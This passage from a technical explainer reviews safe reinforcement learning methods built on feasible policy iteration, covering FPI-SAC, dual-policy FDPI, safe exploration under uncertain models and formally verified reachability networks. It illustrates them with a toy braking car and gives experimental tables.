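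With the decay function, this implies that the algorithm finds the whole maximum feasible region within n iterations on a system with n states. If a policy ever violates the constraint, it does so within n − 1 steps, because a trajectory that returns to an earlier state before violating repeats the same loop forever. So F is either zero or at least γⁿ⁻¹. The initial gap is at most 1, and after n iterations it is at most γⁿ, which is smaller than γⁿ⁻¹. In a feasible state F* is zero, so F must be zero as well.

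The bound is usually very loose. In the braking example, with its grid of 50 legal states, two updates are always enough. The second can be needed at (6, 3), where both actions lead to a state with a decay value of 0.81 under the coasting policy. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of coasting, the car crashes, and the next update corrects the choice.

The guarantee for value is weaker. Any shortfall relative to the best policy that never leaves the *starting* policy's feasible region shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration. If training starts with a policy that always coasts, that region contains only stationary cars, and the bound doesn't cover (5, 2). But one can restart the argument from any later policy. After at most n iterations the region is the maximum one, and from then on the bound limits the distance to the true constrained optimum.

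All of this holds for a finite, deterministic system that the algorithm knows exactly. The algorithm has to visit every state in each iteration, compute V and F without error, and predict the next state for every action. Uncertainty about the system undermines the constraint F(x′) = 0 in particular, because one action may then have several possible next states, some of them outside the feasible region. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses this case by replacing the feasible region with a "feasible zone" of state-action pairs, defined relative to an uncertain model, and allowing exploration only inside the zone.

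### The neural version

For continuous systems, Yang and colleagues combine the method with soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to form FPI-SAC. One network learns the decay function from sampled transitions. Its outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, never exactly at 0, so the algorithm treats a state as feasible if its output is below 0.1. At their discount factor of 0.99, a true decay value below 0.1 means that the next 229 steps are free of violations. Using this threshold therefore means assuming that a policy that stays safe for that long will stay safe forever.

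Inside the region, the policy maximises its estimated value plus a logarithmic barrier,

(1/t) log(0.1 − F(x′)),

which drops towards minus infinity as F(x′) approaches the threshold. This is the interior point method from optimisation (its barrier has nothing to do with control barrier functions). The weight 1/t shrinks gradually during training, so that the policy can move closer to the boundary. Outside the region, the policy only minimises F.

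Yang and colleagues choose the barrier because the previous policy already satisfies the constraint, and an interior point method that starts from such a solution keeps every intermediate solution within the constraint too. They argue that this preserves the growth of the feasible region. The neural version doesn't guarantee this, because the barrier enforces the boundary that the network has learned, which may be wrong, and a gradient step that improves the policy in one state can also change its actions in others. The algorithm also goes back to training the policy and its value estimates together.

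### Results on twelve tasks

The experiments cover twelve tasks, including grid worlds, classic control problems and robot navigation. The four control tasks are the most informative because their dynamics are known. In these, the agent has to follow another car at a fixed distance, keep a car in its lane, balance a pendulum, or fly a quadrotor in a circle within a range of altitudes. For each task, Yang and colleagues started episodes from a grid of feasible states, so every violation was avoidable, and averaged the results over three training runs.

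In the table, the first number is the percentage of episodes with a violation. The second is the return relative to MPC with an accurate model, on a scale where 0 matches MPC and −100 matches a random policy.

| Method | Cruise control | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI-SAC | 0 / −0.01 | 0 / −0.25 | 0 / −0.10 | 0 / −0.03 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 / −0.20 | 0 / −0.22 | 0 / −0.59 | 8.89 / −5.81 |
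| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.78 / −1.54 | 8.70 / −0.36 | 2.90 / −0.62 | 100 / −94.34 |
| CPO | 4.17 / +0.17 | 100 / −17.56 | 0 / −0.04 | 0 / −0.06 |
| SAC with a barrier function | 4.17 / −0.07 | 0 / −3.84 | 8.70 / −1.34 | 31.11 / −28.43 |

FPI-SAC is the only method with no violations on any of the four tasks, and its return is always within 0.25% of MPC's. CPO violated the constraint in every lane-keeping episode.

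On individual tasks, FPI-SAC's lead is smaller or absent. SAC-Lagrangian, the baseline most similar to FPI-SAC, was equally safe on three of the four tasks and earned slightly more reward on lane keeping, though the difference is well within the spread between runs. On the pendulum, CPO was equally safe and earned more reward. The argument for FPI-SAC therefore depends on its consistency across tasks.

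The grids also seem to have been small. The violation rates all match grids of 24 starting states for cruise control, 23 each for lane keeping and the pendulum, and 15 for the quadrotor. If so, the zero violation rates come from about 255 episodes in total. Safety reduced reward only slightly on these tasks. An MPC controller that ignored the constraint violated it in 17% to 100% of episodes, but its return was at most 1.14% higher.

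On the navigation tasks, where a robot must avoid hazards it senses by lidar, FPI-SAC's costs were near zero but not zero. Its returns were comparable to or higher than those of the baselines.

The comparison with barrier functions is the least informative. Yang and colleagues wrote the barriers by hand, with one formula for each control task and one for all the navigation tasks, using coefficients such as 1.8 for a car's position in its lane and 3.2 for the square of its heading angle. A valid barrier that the controller can always satisfy would have prevented every violation from starts inside its region. The violations on three of the four control tasks therefore point to a poor formula, a region that excluded some feasible starts, or a policy that failed to obey the constraint, and the results do not show which.

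## When a learned feasible region is wrong, and how to check it

Training by region only works if the region's boundary is known, and a neural network has to estimate that boundary from sampled episodes. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh et al., 2026), from Li's group, reports that this estimate tends to get worse as the policy becomes safer, and calls this the safety paradox. A safer policy violates the constraint less often, so the algorithm has fewer violations to learn from. The learned feasibility function then becomes less accurate, and the next policy may be less safe. Sparse rewards don't cause this problem, because a policy finds rewards more often as it improves.

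### Fewer crashes, worse estimates

Suppose the toy car's only mistake is that it coasts at (3, 2) in one episode out of ten, and then crashes. A hundred episodes from (3, 2) contain about ten crashes, and the estimated crash rate is typically off by about 30% of its true value. If further training cuts the rate to one in a hundred, the typical error rises to about 100%. In 37% of hundred-episode batches, no crash occurs, and the algorithm would classify the policy as safe from (3, 2).

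Yang and colleagues analyse the effect for the constraint decay function, which is the average of γᴺ over trajectories when chance plays a part. N is again the number of steps to the first violation. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the algorithm averages K independent trajectories, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 trajectories, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 10 give a bound of 2.7%. A safer policy with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50 gives a bound of 193%. A second theorem shows that the safer of two policies has the larger σ in states that are far from a violation but infeasible under both, provided that each policy moves closer to the violation at least half the time and some further assumptions hold.

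The bound greatly overstates the error. Its larger term does not contain K, so 188 of the 193 percentage points would remain however many trajectories one sampled, but the true error of an average of independent samples shrinks towards zero as K grows. If N is roughly normally distributed, the typical error is about 1% in the first case and 5% in the second. This happens because the proof compares both the estimate and the true value with γ^μ and adds the two differences, although they largely cancel.

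The theorem also assumes that N has a finite mean in every infeasible state, which implies that a violation is certain eventually. This excludes the most natural case, the toy car that makes an occasional mistake. That car usually stops and never crashes, so its N has no finite mean. The theory therefore gives a plausible direction for the effect, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

### A second policy that seeks violations

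Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) remedies this by collecting violations on purpose. It trains a second policy, the dual policy, to violate the constraint as soon as possible. Whenever the running share of samples that the algorithm considers feasible exceeds 95%, the dual policy collects half of the new data. The total number of samples stays the same.

Data from the dual policy over-represent dangerous situations, so the algorithm reweights the data. It multiplies each sample's loss by an estimate of how likely the original policy was to reach that situation, relative to the dual policy. The estimate is the product of the probability ratios for each action along the way. If every action is half as likely under the original policy, a sample ten steps into an episode has a weight of about 1/1000 and hardly affects training.

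A limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, therefore keeps the two policies close. The limit of 5 is loose, because at that divergence a typical weight would shrink by a factor of about 150 per step. The policies presumably have to stay much closer than that for the dual data to matter late in an episode.

Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. A simulated robot navigates under safety constraints in eight of the tasks and runs or swims under a speed limit in the other six. Every algorithm got the same number of samples, and each result is the average of five training runs. The comparison with plain feasible policy iteration (FPI) is the most useful because the two algorithms differ only in the dual policy.

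Under plain FPI, violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks by the end of training. With FDPI's dual policy, the share was about ten times higher in most tasks. On four navigation tasks, Yang and colleagues compared the learned feasibility function with actual outcomes on 100,000 states. FDPI's errors clustered tightly around zero, while plain FPI's were far more spread out. The dual policy also takes the robot to places it would otherwise not visit, so some of the improvement may come from wider coverage rather than from the violations.

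The table gives results from the last tenth of training on three tasks. The first number is the average number of violating steps per episode, and the second is the return.

| Method | Point robot, reach goal | Point robot, push box | Humanoid, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDPI | 0.09 / 25.8 | 0.44 / 22.7 | 0.01 / 5,270 |
| Plain FPI | 0.61 / 26.5 | 0.78 / 19.1 | 0.09 / 5,351 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.09 / 14.7 | 2.27 / 14.5 | 0.10 / 5,213 |
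| DSAC-T with fixed penalty | 0.58 / 24.7 | 0.38 / 21.1 | 0.05 / 5,229 |

On the goal task, the dual policy cut violations by a factor of almost seven and lowered return only slightly. On the pushing task, the difference between FDPI and plain FPI was within the spread between runs. DSAC-T, an unconstrained algorithm from Li's group, did surprisingly well with only a fixed penalty for each violation, and it had slightly fewer violations than FDPI on the pushing task. Averaged over all 14 tasks, FDPI had the fewest violations. Plain FPI had the highest average return, and FDPI's was almost the same.

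Varying the trigger for the dual policy further supports the paradox. Yang and colleagues measured violations on eight tasks as a percentage of those under PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint. Lowering the trigger made the dual policy active more often. As they lowered it from 98% to 95% and then 90%, average violations fell from 0.7% to 0.3% and then 0.1%. At a trigger of 50%, the average rose to 2%, possibly because the data had drifted too far from the original policy.

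The feasibility threshold of 0.1, which FDPI keeps from its predecessor, remains a source of error that more violating data can't correct. In a stochastic environment, the decay value is at most the probability of a violation, so a state with a 10% chance of a crash can be classified as feasible. Halving the threshold to 0.05 reduced violations from 0.3% to less than 0.1% of PPO's, but lowered the average return by about 6%.

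Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the feasible region is guaranteed to grow, but only for the exact algorithm. The training curves for plain FPI with neural networks had spikes in violations even at the end of training. Unlucky starting positions may explain some of them, but repeated spikes suggest that the policy keeps losing safety it had already gained. The dual policy makes these losses smaller and rarer but doesn't restore the guarantee.

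### Learning on a real system

Crashing on purpose is acceptable in a simulator, and Yang and colleagues intend FDPI only for training in simulation. A car that learns on the road needs every intermediate policy to be safe, a requirement known as safe exploration. *Feasible Policy Iteration With Guaranteed Safe Exploration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies feasible policy iteration to this setting. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (February 2026) examines how far such exploration can go.

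Its method, safe equilibrium exploration, starts from an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The system is deterministic.
- The true next state is always in the model's set.
- The designer knows an upper bound L on the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state and action change slightly.
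- At least some state-action pairs are provably safe before exploration begins.

The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It computes the largest zone of state-action pairs that is safe under the uncertain model, using a worst-case version of the decay function's equation:

G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ max min G(x′, u′).

The maximum runs over the next states x′ that the model allows, and the minimum over the actions u′ available there. A pair belongs to the zone if G is zero. The system then explores the zone and records the actual outcomes, and the algorithm uses L to rule out outcomes elsewhere. The two steps repeat until neither the zone nor the model changes, which is the equilibrium in the title.

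Suppose the toy car's designer knows that the brakes work at speed 1 but might do nothing at higher speeds. Every state with speed 2 or more is then outside the zone, because in the worst case the car never slows down. Braking at (4, 1) leads to (3, 0). Braking at (4, 2) leads to (2, 1) if the brakes work and to (2, 2) if they don't. The two starting points are 1 apart, so if L is 1.8, their outcomes can be at most 1.8 apart. Since (2, 1) is √2 ≈ 1.41 from (3, 0) and (2, 2) is √5 ≈ 2.24 from it, the algorithm can rule out (2, 2) and conclude that the brakes work at speed 2 without having tried them. The car can then drive at speed 2 wherever it has room to stop, and the same argument extends to speed 3.

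If the designer sets L to 2.3 instead, both outcomes remain possible and the car never goes faster than 1. The toy car's true constant is √3 ≈ 1.73, so 2.3 is a valid bound but too loose to be useful.

The experiments show the same sensitivity. On a double integrator, which has the same true constant, exploration reached 100% of the maximum feasible zone after eight rounds with L = 1.73. It also reached 100% with L = 1.9, but only 1% with L = 2.0. The initial knowledge mattered just as much. When the radius of the area where the algorithm started with the true model was halved, exploration stopped at 0.4%. Exploration reached 52% of the zone for a pendulum and 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle.

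There were no violations on any task, as the assumptions guarantee. The difficulty in practice is choosing L, because a value below the true constant can rule out the true outcome and void the guarantee. The paper suggests starting with a high estimate and gradually lowering it with help from recorded data, so the procedure's safety depends on a statistical estimate.

The algorithm is also hard to scale. Ruling out every impossible outcome amounts to an NP-hard problem on graphs, so the algorithm uses a simpler test that misses some of them. Even that test takes time proportional to the cube of the number of state-action pairs in the worst case. The double integrator had about 6,400 pairs and the unicycle about 36,000. The paper proposes neural networks for larger systems, but these would bring back the approximation errors that the exact method avoids.

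Offline training learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so it avoids danger during training but can't collect violations that are missing from the data. Zheng and colleagues' feasibility-guided diffusion model (2024) and the 2026 work on latent feasibility guidance both train offline. For tasks with a destination, *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration*, by Qin, Yang and colleagues, also uses the goal to narrow the search, because much of the exploration inside a feasible region doesn't help reach the goal.

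### Proving that a region is safe

None of these methods shows that a region learned by a neural network is correct. Even a perfect fit can be wrong, because practical versions of the reachability function include a discount factor. Their equation for a fixed policy is

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(x′)}.

Under full braking, the toy car goes from (9, 4) through (5, 3), (2, 2) and (0, 1) and ends one unit past the line. With γ = 0.9, V is 1 at the end, 0.9 at (0, 1), 0.61 at (2, 2), 0.05 at (5, 3) and −0.86 at (9, 4). The negative value marks (9, 4) as safe, although the car crashes from there. The large distance from the obstacle at (9, 4) outweighs the discounted later crash.

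*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) corrects such errors and then proves that none remain. The proof checks that every state with V(x) ≤ 0 satisfies the constraint and that the policy's next state also has V(x′) ≤ 0. These conditions make the region invariant under the policy, so a proof about one step covers all future steps.

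A region that fails the check may still be safe. Suppose a car with a top speed of 3 always brakes, and a network has learned the region d ≥ 2v. Every state in this region is safe, but braking at d = 6, v = 3 leads to d = 3, v = 2, which is outside the region. The two conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary under Yang and colleagues' definition, which admits any set of states from which the policy stays safe. Yang and colleagues present them as both.

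Training the network to exclude (6, 3) would fix this error, but excluding states this way can shrink the region until nothing is left. Yang and colleagues counteract this by also adding states that satisfy the constraint and enter the region in one step. Here, (1, 1) can be added because it leads to (0, 0). Then (3, 2) can be added because it leads to (1, 1), and (6, 3) no longer leads out of the region. The result is the maximum feasible region for speeds up to 3.

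Training has three stages. The network first learns an approximate reachability function. A gradient-based search then moves along the region's boundary, where counterexamples tend to lie, and finds batches of them for the network to train on. When the search finds no more, an exact solver looks for any that remain. Each neuron in these networks either outputs zero or passes its input on, so the network is linear for any pattern of active neurons. The solver can therefore treat the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and either find a counterexample or prove that there is none. A network with 64 neurons can have up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, so the first stage includes a penalty that makes neighbouring states more likely to share a pattern.

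The method produced a verified region on all nine tasks, which have two to six state variables. The table lists five of these tasks, with the share of the policy's feasible states that the verified region kept and how long the final proof took on a desktop processor.

| Task | State variables | Feasible states kept | Final proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96% | 3.9 s |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 75% | 1.4 s |
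| Cart-pole | 4 | 40% | 171.5 s |
| Robot dog | 5 | 87% | 311.9 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 40% | 5.5 s |

The robot arm needed 15 verification attempts and about 14 minutes in total after the first stage. Nonlinear dynamics generally made the final proof slower. The method may fail on other systems because counterexamples keep appearing, the solver exceeds its time limit, or the region shrinks to nothing.

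On most of the tasks, the proof does not apply to the original system. The solver requires piecewise linear functions, so Yang and colleagues replaced nonlinear dynamics and constraints with neural networks fitted to data. They treat the fitted system as the one they verify and leave exact verification of the nonlinear system to future work. The proof covers the original system only for the double integrator and lane keeping, the two tasks with both linear dynamics and linear constraints. The value networks are also small, with two layers of 32 neurons, compared with 256 per layer in the FDPI experiments. In eight of the tasks, the policy was a simple linear controller rather than a learned one, though such a controller can still serve as the fallback in a safety filter for a learned policy.

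An unverified region can include unsafe states, as happened with the robot dog. In 2024, He and colleagues trained a reachability network for it and used the network as a safety filter on a real robot. In simulation, Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network rated as safe but from which the robot later violated the constraint. Their verified network rated every state along the same path as unsafe.

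*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves the learned function as it is, but bounds its error. Adding a constant ε to the exact solution of the discounted reachability equation changes the equation by exactly λε, where λ is the discount rate. A bound on how far the learned function is from satisfying the equation therefore gives a bound on its error. Shifting the function up and down by that error bound gives two sets, one certain to lie inside the true set and the other certain to contain it. The distance between them shows how much the learned boundary could be off, which a pass-or-fail check does not. The paper uses an automated logic solver to carry out the proof for a double integrator, the simplest of the nine systems that Yang and colleagues verified.
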